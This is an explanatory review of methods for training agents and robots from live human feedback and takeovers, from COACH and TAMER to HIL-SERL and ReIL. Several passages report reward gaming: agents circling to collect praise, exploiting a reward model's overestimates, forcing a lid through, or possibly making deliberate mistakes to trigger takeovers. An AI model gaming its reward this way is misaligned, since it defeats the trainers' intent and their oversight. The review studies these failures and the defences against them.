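
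COACH avoids this problem by treating the trainer's feedback as an advantage, so a change of sign is normal when the robot's behavior changes. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate this with three actions worth 2, 5 and 8, which could be the robot's left, middle and right corridors. If the robot usually takes the left corridor, its state value is about 2, and the middle corridor has an advantage of 5 − 2, or +3. If it usually takes the right corridor, the state value is about 8, and the middle corridor's advantage is 5 − 8, or −3. The trainer who praised the middle corridor and later punished it was consistent, because she was comparing it with what the robot usually did.

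MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers use the same techniques deliberately. Trainers reward an imperfect response until the animal has learned it and then stop accepting it, as Skinner did with the dog and the rising line. They also give larger rewards for larger improvements, and reduce the rewards as a good habit becomes established. In Wang's example, a puppy gets a big treat the first time it sits, while a trained adult dog may get nothing for sitting. Feedback equal to the advantage has all these properties. As the right-hand corridor becomes the robot's usual choice, its advantage shrinks towards zero, and the trainer can stop pressing without the robot forgetting to choose it.

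| Reading | Algorithm | What +1 means | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Q-learning | A payment to collect, now and in future | A payment of zero |
| Action value | TAMER | A sample of how good the action is | Nothing |
| Evidence about the right action | Advise, SABL | The action is probably right | Nothing in Advise; in SABL, it depends on the trainer's habits |
| Advantage | COACH | Better than the agent's usual behaviour | No reason to change |

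None of these readings accounts for the trainers who praised an empty bowl, because an agent using any of them would apply the reward to something it had already done.

### How COACH turns feedback into learning

COACH is an actor-critic algorithm. The actor is the agent's policy, which depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ. The critic normally estimates values and calculates, after each step, how much better or worse the step turned out than expected. On average, this number equals the advantage. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer's feedback.

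The update comes from asking how to change θ so as to increase ρ, the total discounted reward the agent can expect. The direction of fastest increase is the gradient, written ∇ρ, and a standard theorem gives it as

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a)

Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits situation *s*, with later visits discounted, and ∇π(a|s) is the change in θ that makes action *a* more likely. The formula increases the probability of each action in proportion to its value. The agent cannot add up every situation and action, but it samples them simply by acting. Because it takes common actions more often than rare ones, it has to divide by the probability of the action to avoid counting the common ones too heavily. The update for a single step is then

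Δθ = α × Q(s, a) × ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

where α is the step size.

The probabilities of all the actions in a situation add up to 1, so making one more likely must make the others less likely by the same total amount. The terms ∇π(a|s) therefore add up to zero. Subtracting the same quantity from the value of every action in a situation makes no difference on average, and that quantity can be the state value V(s). Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage, so the trainer's feedback *f* can take its place:

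Δθ = α × f × ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

Suppose the delivery robot keeps one number in θ for each of three corridors and chooses a corridor with probability proportional to e raised to that number. For this policy, ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s) is 1 − π(a|s) for the corridor taken and −π(b|s) for each other corridor b. All three numbers start at 0, so each corridor has a probability of one third. The robot takes the right corridor, the trainer gives +3, and α is 0.1. The number for that corridor rises by 0.1 × 3 × 2/3, or 0.2, and the other two fall by 0.1 each. The robot will now take the right corridor about 40% of the time. If the trainer had given no feedback, *f* would have been 0 and θ would not have changed.

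Real-time COACH, a version for robots that act many times a second, pairs each press with the action from *d* steps ago to allow for the trainer's reaction time. It also spreads the credit over still earlier actions with an eligibility trace. The trace, *e*, is a fading record of recent actions:

e ← λe + g
θ ← θ + α × f × e

where g is ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s) for the action *d* steps ago. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the record fades. An action *k* steps before the one at delay *d* gets credit in proportion to λᵏ. With λ = 0, only a single action gets credit, while a λ close to 1 lets one press reinforce a long sequence.

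A trainer may want either, so real-time COACH keeps several traces and lets her choose among them, for example with different buttons. Wang found this useful after a pilot study in which some enthusiastic trainers pressed so often that learning became unstable. Long traces cause trouble if trainers report whether an action was better or worse than usual but not by how much. Suppose the robot takes the right corridor eight times in ten and each of the other two once in ten, which gives advantages of +0.9, −2.1 and −5.1. Weighted by frequency, these average zero, so on average they add nothing to the credit for earlier actions. If the trainer presses +1 for the right corridor and −1 for the others, the average is +0.6, and a long trace adds this surplus to the credit for every earlier action, good or bad. Wang solved this by using a short trace for frequent feedback and a long one for occasional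 verdicts on a whole stretch of behaviour.

### Matching the algorithm to the feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared Q-learning, TAMER and COACH on an 8-by-5 grid, using computed feedback instead of human feedback. The agent had to travel from one corner to another on the same edge, and six forbidden squares lay on the direct path. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times and stopped any attempt that took more than 1,000 steps.

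| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 on forbidden squares | Learned the task | Could fail to learn | Poor with no trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Fixed judgements: mostly +1 for each right action | Fell into reward cycles | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| Advantage over the agent's current policy | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still failed after 100 attempts | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

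With fixed judgements, Q-learning failed because of the kind of loop described earlier. The agent received +1 for each right action and a bonus of +5 at the goal, but the whole direct route was still worth only about 13, compared with about 50 for going back and forth.

TAMER's result under advantage feedback calls for some caution, because MacGlashan and colleagues tested a simplified version. According to the update rule they give, this version added a fraction of each signal to a running total, whereas TAMER normally corrects its predictions towards each signal. Old praise would stay in that total until punishment cancelled it, which may have made it harder for the agent to adjust when the feedback changed sign.

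They then tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot, which chose every 33 milliseconds whether to go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. It sensed the amounts of pink and orange in different parts of its camera image. The trainer, one of the researchers, could not see what the robot was detecting and gave feedback using a game controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4.

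The first two buttons used a trace with λ = 0.95, so credit halved in under half a second. The +4 button used λ = 0.9999, so credit took almost four minutes to halve, and the trainer could reinforce nearly everything the robot had done since training began. The delay *d* was six steps, or about a fifth of a second.

The robot learned five behaviours with the same settings. Training and checking each one took less than two minutes in total. Three were direct responses to a pink ball. In ball following, the robot drove up to the ball. In push–pull, it approached when the ball was far away and backed off when it was near. In hide, it turned away from a distant ball and backed away from a near one.

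The other two behaviours combined things the robot had already learned. To make it alternate between the ball and an orange-topped cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then to do the same with the cylinder. When both were present, the robot went back and forth between them. To teach it to drive to the cylinder, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4 when it arrived. This one press reinforced turning towards the cylinder, approaching it and stopping, and the robot could then find the cylinder without the ball.

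TAMER learned the three direct responses but failed at both combined behaviours. After training with the cylinder, the TAMER robot had partly forgotten how to approach the ball and drifted off course. It also could not learn from the single +4 given at the cylinder, because TAMER spreads credit over a fraction of a second and most of the journey fell outside that window.

The forgetting comes from treating feedback as a sample of a fixed quantity. To show this, the researchers used many rapid presses to teach a TAMER robot to stay still near the ball, then taught it to move forward near the cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove off. Suppose the rapid presses had raised the predicted feedback for staying to 6, while the prediction for moving forward was 4. A single +1 is well below 6, so with a step size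 of 0.5 the prediction for staying drops to 3.5, and moving forward becomes the better choice. In COACH, by contrast, any positive press makes the action more likely.

The study shows that COACH can work quickly on a physical robot, but it provides little evidence about ordinary trainers, because the only trainer was a researcher who knew the algorithm and deliberately used the teaching strategies it was designed for. The results were also qualitative. Wang later found that, in simulation, neither COACH nor TAMER could learn five complicated tasks built from simpler parts. An alternative method, in which a person trains each part separately and the agent joins them using formal logic, handled all five.

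### What the convergence proof assumes

"Convergent" in COACH's name refers to a mathematical guarantee that, if the trainer gives the right kind of feedback, the policy will settle at a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change can improve. The feedback only has to equal, on average, the action value Q(s, a) minus some quantity that is the same for every action in a given situation, so it does not have to equal the advantage exactly.

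Some human habits are therefore harmless on average when each press affects a single action. If a kind trainer adds 2 to every signal she gives at the junction, the extra 2 cancels out. If she has not noticed how much the robot has improved and still compares it with its old self, her outdated standard shifts the signals for all three corridors equally, so that shift cancels out too. But with a long trace, the extra praise also reaches earlier actions, so the agent may learn to seek out situations in which the trainer is generous, and reward cycles become possible again.

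The proof is much stricter about the differences between actions. The trainer must know how much better one action is than another in the long run, which depends on what the agent will do next. A shortcut through a narrow doorway is valuable to a robot that can steer through it, but not to one that will get stuck. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer could know the agent's policy exactly only by looking inside the agent, and in practice can only estimate it by watching. The guarantee also does not cover a trainer who is wrong about which corridor is best.

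Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, compared advantage feedback with two other kinds. In reward feedback, the trainer reports only the immediate reward for an action. In policy feedback, she gives 1 if the action matches the behaviour she has in mind and 0 if it does not. Shah and colleagues argued that the original COACH should converge properly with advantage feedback but, because it ignores the discount factor, may settle on a poor policy with the other two.

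Their example is a choice between two paths. The right path gives only an immediate reward of 10, while the left path gives 4 immediately and 10 one step later. With a discount factor of γ, the left path is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH with reward feedback behaves as if γ were 1, so it goes left even when the task's γ is below 0.6.

Shah and colleagues modified COACH to create episodic COACH (E-COACH), which multiplies each signal by γᵗ, where *t* is the number of steps since the episode began, and uses a trace that does not fade within an episode. They proved that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback. With reward feedback, its average update matches that of REINFORCE, an algorithm that increases the probability of actions in proportion to the total reward that follows them. With advantage feedback, the unfading trace causes no problem because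 the advantages of later actions average zero.

The proof for policy feedback assumes that an agent following the trainer's intended policy will go on collecting 1s forever, which is the largest total possible. Many tasks do not meet this condition. If the episode ends at the goal, the 1s end too, and an agent with a high γ may again do better by going back and forth. This may explain why Shah and colleagues expect Q-learning to learn the intended behaviour from policy feedback, whereas MacGlashan and colleagues saw it fall into reward cycles with very similar signals.

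Shah and colleagues also compared E-COACH, Q-learning and TAMER on a 10-by-10 grid, averaging ten runs of 150 episodes for each combination of algorithm and feedback type. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three types. TAMER did well with policy feedback, had difficulty with advantages and performed poorly with immediate rewards, because neither TAMER nor this type of feedback takes an action's later consequences into account. As in MacGlashan and colleagues' grid, a formula generated the feedback, which was always correct. Shah and colleagues cite Ho's 2019 article as evidence that people do not usually give immediate rewards as feedback, so E-COACH's advantage over COACH with immediate rewards may matter little with human trainers.

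E-COACH also gives less weight to corrections later in an episode. With γ = 0.95, a correction at the hundredth step has 0.6% of the weight of one at the start. On a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds, the hundredth step comes after 3.3 seconds, so a trainer would have to restart the episode every few seconds or choose a γ very close to 1.

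## How far has training by live feedback scaled?

The Tetris agents trained with TAMER and the TurtleBot trained with COACH relied on features that people had chosen, such as column heights or the amount of pink in a camera image. A raw image gives an agent tens of thousands of numbers, and no single number represents a hole or a ball. Neural networks can find useful features on their own, but they usually need millions of examples, and a trainer may give only a thousand button presses.

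Researchers have tried to close this gap with three systems. Warnell and colleagues built Deep TAMER in 2017. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks as Deep COACH. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaced button presses with a continuous signal and trained a second network to stand in for the person.

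| System | Task | Trainers | Feedback time per agent | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep TAMER | Atari Bowling | 9 | 15 minutes | Average score passed the trainers' own after 7 minutes | Original TAMER and two deep reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in 15 minutes |
| Deep COACH | Reaching a gold block and patrolling a room in Minecraft | 2, both authors of the paper | 10–15 minutes | Learned both tasks from fewer than 100 signals | Deep TAMER learned the first but stopped often on patrol; original COACH did poorly on both |
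| GUIDE | Bowling, finding treasure in a maze, hide-and-seek | 50 | 5–10 minutes | Success rate in the mazes up to 30% higher than without a trainer | Up to 40 points above a version of Deep TAMER in the mazes; similar on Bowling |

### Learning to see before the trainer arrives

Deep TAMER's input was the two most recent images of the Bowling screen, which together contain 51,200 numbers. Warnell and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a network in two halves. The encoder, *f*, compresses the images into 100 numbers, and the decoder, *g*, tries to rebuild the images from them. Training reduces the average error

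(1/M) Σ ‖s − g(f(s))‖²

over M recorded screens. This needs no human labels, because the correct answer is the original picture, and an agent acting at random can supply the screens. The researchers then discarded the decoder and froze the encoder. The trainer's feedback only had to adjust a small network on top of it, with two layers of 16 units.

The pretrained encoder keeps whatever helps it reconstruct the image, so it may lose an object that is important to the task but covers few pixels. It may also work poorly on scenes that random behaviour never reaches.

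### Using each press more than once

Deep TAMER also stored every press with the steps it might refer to, those between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. The agent learned from each new press immediately, and every ten steps it learned from a random sample of old ones. Trainers pressed about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the agent made about four updates from new presses and ten from stored ones.

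Six of the nine Deep TAMER agents outscored their trainers, and the other three matched them. After 15 minutes of training, the agents' average score exceeded that of a professional game tester. The trainers had played only two games each, so their scores were easy to beat, but the result still supports the idea that people can teach a task better than they can perform it. Deep TAMER's comparison with reinforcement learning now looks less convincing. The two reinforcement learning algorithms that failed at Bowling in 2017 chose an action about 20 times a second. In GUIDE's version of the game, the agent makes one decision per roll, consisting of three numbers, and an agent with no trainer did almost as well as one with a trainer.

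Replay is harder to justify in COACH, which treats feedback as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour. Deep COACH stores windows of up to ten steps, each ending with a press, and adjusts the credit for an old action by how much its probability has changed:

e ← λe + [π_now(a|s) / π_then(a|s)] × g

Here *e* is the eligibility trace and *g* is the direction that makes the action more likely, as in the original algorithm. If the agent chose an action with probability 0.6 and would now choose it with probability 0.3, that action counts half as much.

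This ratio corrects for how often the agent takes an action, but not for changes in the trainer's standard. If the delivery robot was praised as a beginner for taking the middle corridor, replay will reuse that praise even after the robot has learned to take the right one, when the same choice would deserve a −1. Arumugam and colleagues saw occasional lapses after updates from memory, with the agent cutting across the middle of the room it was supposed to patrol. It usually recovered after a few more updates, whereas Deep TAMER sometimes forgot the task permanently.

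Trainers also need to see that their feedback has an effect. Deep COACH always takes its most probable action, and it includes a term that keeps the probabilities close to equal. If three actions have probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, one or two presses can change which action the agent takes, whereas at 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 the trainer might press many times and see no difference. The original COACH agent sometimes got stuck this way, repeating one action whatever the trainer did.

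Deep COACH needed about a tenth as many feedback signals as Deep TAMER had used on Bowling, but its tasks were simple. The agent could only move forward, turn left or turn right in a 10-by-10 room, and the researchers slowed Minecraft to a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react. They ran five trials of the first task and three of the second, and left testing with ordinary users for future work.

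### Continuous feedback

GUIDE's 50 trainers had no previous knowledge of the tasks or the algorithm. Instead of pressing buttons, they moved a mouse pointer over a window to rate the agent from −1 to +1 at every step. The system shifted each rating back by a fixed delay, two seconds in Bowling and one second in the mazes, and added it to the task reward:

r = r_human + r_task

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then learned from the total, with a discount factor of 0.99. This treats feedback as reward, which caused Knox and Stone's agents to go round in circles collecting praise. GUIDE's maze tasks guard against this because the agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 10 for reaching the target. Even constant praise of +1 only cancels the penalty, so an agent that wanders forever earns nothing. On a task without such a penalty, agents could again learn to circle for praise.

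GUIDE's large advantage over Deep TAMER is hard to interpret because GUIDE's agents learned from both the task reward and the trainer, while Deep TAMER's learned only from the trainer. A fairer comparison is with the same algorithm without a trainer, and GUIDE matched its performance in half the time. Some of the benefit came from exploration, since the guided agents were already uncovering the treasure maze faster after two minutes of feedback.

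The results also depended on who gave the feedback. Before training, the participants took six short tests of skills such as reaction time and mentally rotating shapes. The 15 with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole, and the two tests of spatial reasoning best predicted how well the agents performed.

### A model that replaces the trainer

GUIDE's trainers rated the agent for ten minutes, while a neural network learned to predict the rating they would give each action in each situation. After the trainers left, the agent continued to learn from the network's ratings of its new behaviour, unlike a TAMER agent, which stops learning when its trainer leaves.

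Zhang and colleagues checked this model mainly by looking at its predictions on unseen behaviour, and considered them sensible. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), a later paper from the same group, reports a serious weakness. In the recorded sessions, the same person had often given very different ratings to nearly identical moments at least 100 steps apart.

Suppose a trainer gives +0.6 when the agent wanders through the maze in the first minute, because at least it is exploring. In the eighth minute she gives −0.6 for the same wandering, because she now expects the agent to head for the treasure. A model that minimises squared error will predict 0 for both, and the agent learns nothing from either judgement. Ji and Chen call such feedback inconsistent, but policy-dependent feedback would look the same. The trainer may know exactly what she wants at each moment, while the model has no input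 for how good the agent was at the time.

Their remedy is to compare ratings only with others given at nearly the same time. Ten consecutive ratings cover about five seconds and provide 45 pairs. In each pair, the behaviour with the higher rating counts as preferred, unless the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, which counts as a tie. A reward model, *r*, then learns to make the preferred behaviour score higher, using the formula

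P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the model predicts a 73% chance that the trainer will prefer A. A trainer's general mood or standard cancels out of each comparison, as long as it stays the same for five seconds.

With the 15 trainers who had done best on the cognitive tests, this method improved on GUIDE in all three tasks. With all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE at finding treasure. Ji and Chen then had the 50 trainers' models vote on each pair and trained a new model on the averaged votes. Agents that learned from this model did best overall, and in the two maze tasks they beat agents with a detailed reward designed by experts. However, the votes drew on more than eight hours of human feedback for each maze task, compared with ten minutes for a GUIDE agent. The experiment therefore shows that pooling people's judgements helps, but not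 that the method gets more from an individual trainer's time.

A simulated trainer can introduce other errors that voting does not remove. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no trainer ever rated, so the model's ratings there are guesses. An agent trained to maximise those ratings will tend to find situations that the model rates too highly. If most trainers share a mistaken belief about the task, the vote among their models will reflect it too. A live trainer might notice that something had gone wrong, but the model will keep giving the same ratings throughout training.

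### Judging moments afterwards

DeepMind researchers applied human judgements to a much richer setting by giving up live correction. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson et al., 2022) began with agents that had learned by imitating people in a simulated 3D playhouse. People gave these agents instructions in everyday language, and annotators then marked where in the recorded episodes an agent moved closer to or further from its goal. The researchers trained a reward model on these marks by comparing points within the same episode, then trained the agents against that model. The agents improved on all the researchers' measures, including the judgements of people who later interacted with them live.

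Each mark referred to a particular moment, as a button press does. But annotators made the marks after the episode had ended, so the agent could not change course in response, and the annotator could not see whether a correction had worked and try another. The advantages were that annotators did not have to keep up with the agent, and one set of marks could support far more training than anyone could watch.

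### Signals people give without trying

Another way to save effort is to read reactions that people have anyway. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, filmed visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam as they trained TAMER agents to play a version of Super Mario Bros. for up to 15 minutes each. The study involved 561 people aged 6 to 72, and the researchers kept the data of 498. This group was about ten times as large as Zhang and colleagues' group of 50, which they described as the largest in related research.

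The agents learned only from key presses. Afterwards, a neural network predicted from the two seconds of video around each press whether the feedback had been positive or negative. Random guessing was right about half the time.

| What trainers experienced | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66% |
| Told that the agent would also learn from their faces | 70% |
| Saw a leaderboard of friends or family training alongside them | 73% |
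| Both | 78% |

Accuracy was therefore lowest for the people who were not trying to communicate with their faces. These figures also apply only if the system already has the timing of the feedback. In ordinary use, the system would first have to distinguish smiles about the agent from smiles about something else.

Li and colleagues then replayed the recorded sessions with the guesses in place of the key presses. In the first three groups, agents did only slightly better than with random feedback. In the fourth they scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 when every guess was correct. Both scores are poor, since finishing one level earns 100. They were low partly because the guesses were only good or bad, without the weights that TAMER normally gives to feedback.

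Brain signals may reveal a reaction that does not show on the face. When people notice an error, electrodes on the scalp can pick up an error-related potential. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes this as a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. Such signals are faster than a button press and require no deliberate action.

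In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used signals recorded from 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes. Their decoder estimated the probability that each signal indicated an error. It was right 70% to 90% of the time for most people, but barely beat chance for some. They then used 1 − P(error) as the reward to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles.

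Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts using the error signal, compared with 54% using a detailed hand-designed reward. Kim and colleagues call these two results comparable, although results varied widely between runs. The arm never succeeded with only a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions. The 12 people never watched this arm, because the system replayed their old recordings. The experiment therefore suggests that an agent can learn from an error signal of this quality, but it doesn't show how well the method would work with a live observer.

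Accuracy of this kind also becomes less useful as an agent improves. Suppose a decoder correctly classifies 80% of good actions and 80% of bad ones. If half the agent's actions are bad, 80% of the actions the decoder flags as bad really are. If only one action in 20 is bad, the decoder correctly flags 4% of all actions and wrongly flags 19%, so only 17% of the flagged actions are bad.

### Why there is so little new live training

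There is little work from 2025 and 2026 on training agents from live scalar feedback, especially compared with the work on takeovers. Even the newer studies often use old data. Ji and Chen reused the GUIDE sessions, and Kim and colleagues used a public set of brain recordings.

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers human feedback in robotics. It screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and included 20. Ten of these were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. Seven of the 20 used ratings, but the review does not limit these to live ones. Its results also can't be used to compare ratings with takeovers, because its search terms centred on feedback, reward and preferences and would have missed many takeover studies.

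The amount of information in each signal probably explains much of the preference for takeovers. A press for good or bad carries at most one bit, so the thousand or so presses in Deep TAMER carried at most about a thousand bits. Someone who takes over the same game for one minute supplies 1,200 actions. Many of these are repetitive, but each shows the agent what to do, whereas a −1 only rules out one action. That leaves three options when there are four possible actions, and nearly all of them when a robot arm can move in any direction.

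The time people spend watching explains less of this difference, because someone has to watch the agent in either case. It matters more in the comparison with offline methods. Warnell and colleagues noted that the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, which learns from comparisons of recorded behaviour, needed about 10 million steps in a simulator. At 20 steps a second, the rate used for Bowling, a live trainer would have to watch for almost 140 hours. With recordings, people judge only a small sample, and the agent trains as fast as the computer allows.

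Recent studies have continued to collect feedback on recordings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated a fixed set of recorded segments. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested an interface that lets people compare whole groups of recordings. Ten expert users gave 86.7% more preferences with it than they did when comparing pairs for the same amount of time, and seven of the ten sessions produced better policies.

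Live feedback still has an advantage when the person's immediate experience matters. Coroiu and colleagues had people share a virtual space with a moving robot. Feedback that people gave whenever they wanted was a more accurate reflection of how safe they felt than feedback the system asked for. People in this position may have no way to drive the robot, and watching a recording later would not feel the same as having the robot approach them.

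## How does an agent learn when a person takes the controls?

A takeover gives an agent examples from the situations in which it needs them most, and demonstrations recorded beforehand often lack these. Suppose the overseer records herself steering the delivery robot down the middle of a corridor. The robot then learns by imitation, adjusting its policy to reduce the average of

‖π(s) − a‖²

over the recorded steps. Here *a* is the overseer's action in situation *s*, π(s) is the robot's, and the double bars measure the distance between them. The copy is never perfect, so the robot eventually drifts towards a wall. The overseer never drove there, so the recordings give no guidance, and the robot's next action may take it even further off course. Researchers call this distribution shift, the mismatch between the situations an agent trained on and those its own mistakes lead it into.

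### Why small errors grow

Suppose the robot makes one error in every 1,000 steps on familiar ground. The table gives the average number of steps it spends off course, depending on what happens after an error.

| Task length (steps) | Robot never recovers | Robot recovers after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | about 0.5 |
| 200 | 18.8 | about 1 |
| 400 | 70.5 | about 2 |

A robot's regret is how much worse it performs than its overseer over the whole task. If the robot never recovers from an error, regret can grow with the square of the task's length, because a longer task brings more chances of a first error and leaves more steps to go wrong afterwards. Doubling the length can then almost quadruple the regret. If the robot recovers, regret grows only in proportion to the length.

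Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) found a way to get this slower growth in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), starts with demonstrations and then repeats three steps:

1. The robot acts under its current policy and records the situations it reaches.
2. The overseer labels each situation with the action she would have taken.
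3. The robot adds these labels to all its earlier data and trains again.

The data now include views from near the wall, along with the action that leads away from it. If the robot makes errors at a rate of ε in the situations it reaches by itself, its regret over T steps is at most about uTε. Here *u* is the most regret that one error can add if the overseer acts from then on, and in the table it is 5. DAgger therefore helps most when errors are reversible. If one wrong turn sends the robot down a flight of stairs, *u* can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T².

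Labelling is awkward for a person because she must say how she would steer while the robot steers differently. HG-DAgger (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2019) lets her decide when to take control, and the robot then imitates only what she does while in control. According to *ReIL* (Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita, 2022), this greatly reduces the number of corrections needed compared with DAgger.

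Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, compared takeovers with further demonstrations on a two-armed robot that had already learned something about each task. One version received new demonstrations, while others practised with an overseer who could take over, for the same amount of recorded experience. On all four tasks, which included folding a towel and packing a chain into a box, the versions with takeovers got further on average. When the task was fitting a screwdriver bit into a holder, the overseer controlled the robot for only 48 seconds out of almost 22 minutes. Each score comes from just 20 trials, but the results support the idea that brief help in the right situations can be more useful than many minutes of demonstrations in familiar ones.

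### Copying the corrections

HG-DAgger applies the imitation formula to the takeover steps and ignores the robot's own actions. Parnichkun and colleagues point out that the robot then stops improving once it performs well enough to need no corrections. It also learns to recover from trouble but not to avoid the actions that caused it.

Copying can even create new faults. If the overseer steps in only after an error, much of the data consists of recovery movements. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues found in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) that robots trained on such data often made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong.

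Sirius, a system that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robot Learning on the Job*, also uses the robot's own steps, but gives each step a weight, *w*:

average of w × ‖π(s) − a‖²

Here *a* is whatever action the robot carried out, whoever chose it. According to *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), Sirius sets *w* to zero for a fixed number of robot steps before each takeover, because those steps probably led to the problem. The robot can still learn from stretches in which the overseer left it alone. This treats her not stepping in as a sign of trust, so it depends on her paying attention.

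### Adding a task reward

A reinforcement learner can use human takeovers without copying them. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that does this for robot arms. A program that recognises success from camera images rewards the arm only when it completes the task. Operators collect the program's training examples in about five minutes. They then record 20 to 30 demonstrations, after which the arm practises while an operator watches, ready to take over with a 3D mouse.

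One neural network, the critic, estimates action values by reducing the average of

(Q(s, a) − [r + γQ(s′, a′)])²

where *a* is the action the arm carried out and *a′* is the one its policy would choose next. The policy then changes so as to choose actions with higher values, with a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. The operator's actions are therefore not targets to copy. They are examples of what happens after a certain action, and they bring the arm to rewards it would rarely find by itself.

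HIL-SERL gives takeover steps more weight in training by keeping two stores of experience. The first holds demonstrations and takeover steps, and the second holds takeover steps and the robot arm's own steps. Every training batch draws equally from both stores. Suppose the first store holds 2,500 demonstration steps, and the arm has since practised for 20,000 steps, with an operator controlling 1,000 of them. Takeover steps then make up 5% of the practice but about 17% of each batch.

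Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation learning from the same amount of human data. The table shows most of their tasks.

| Task | Training time (hours) | Success: imitation | Success: HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt: imitation | Seconds per attempt: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
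| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | – | – |

The researchers considered live correction impractical for Jenga and used 30 demonstrations instead, so the Jenga result is not evidence for takeovers. Corrections probably mattered a great deal on the other tasks. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) later tested the same kind of learner on two tasks without corrections or other assistance, and its success rate was 0% on both.

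The arm became faster than the imitators because discounting makes an earlier reward worth more. With γ = 0.97, success after 50 steps is worth about 0.22 at the start of the attempt, while success after 30 steps is worth about 0.40. Imitation provides no such incentive for speed. As in Knox and Stone's action biasing, the person influences which actions the learner tries, while the task reward determines which it should keep. An operator's slow or clumsy technique therefore need not limit the arm, provided that the reward correctly recognises success.

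This also makes the definition of success important. In one of Iavorskaia and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to fit a lid into an opening one edge at a time. HIL-SERL sometimes learned to push the lid straight through, which was quick but could damage the parts. Its success rate was 84%, but it would have been 100% if those attempts had counted as successes.

Luo and colleagues' operators took over often at first and less often as the arm improved. The arm learned faster when the operators made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. Even so, the total help can be large. In Lin and colleagues' tests of HIL-SERL, people controlled 39% of training steps for moving a ring, 77% for folding a towel, and an average of 54% across five tasks.

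### When a rescue looks like success

Long takeovers can make a reinforcement learner overestimate the value of its mistakes. Suppose a robot turns a peg the wrong way, and the operator takes over and inserts it ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1, this can raise the estimated value of the wrong turn towards 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. Without the operator, the robot would have failed and earned nothing. Luo and colleagues therefore advise operators against repeatedly using long takeovers to finish the task, especially early in training.

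Parnichkun and colleagues warn that a robot could even learn to make mistakes on purpose, because a takeover brings higher rewards than it can earn by itself. Their method, ReIL, treats each takeover as the end of an episode, so later rewards no longer count towards the action that led to it. That action receives a fixed penalty, which must be lower than

(lowest task reward per step) / (1 − γ)

The penalty for a takeover must be below the total discounted reward of an agent that earns the lowest possible reward forever. If that reward is −1 and γ is 0.99, the total is −100. Any action that leads to a takeover is then worth less than any action that does not. RLIF uses a similar penalty but needs no task reward.

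ReIL also keeps some imitation. Its policy maximises

αQ(s, π(s)) − w × ‖π(s) − a‖²

where α sets the importance of the estimated values. The weight *w* is 1 for the overseer's actions and was 0.1 for the robot's own in tests with a wheeled robot indoors. There, ReIL learned quickly from a small number of corrections and avoided the drop in performance that HG-DAgger suffered.

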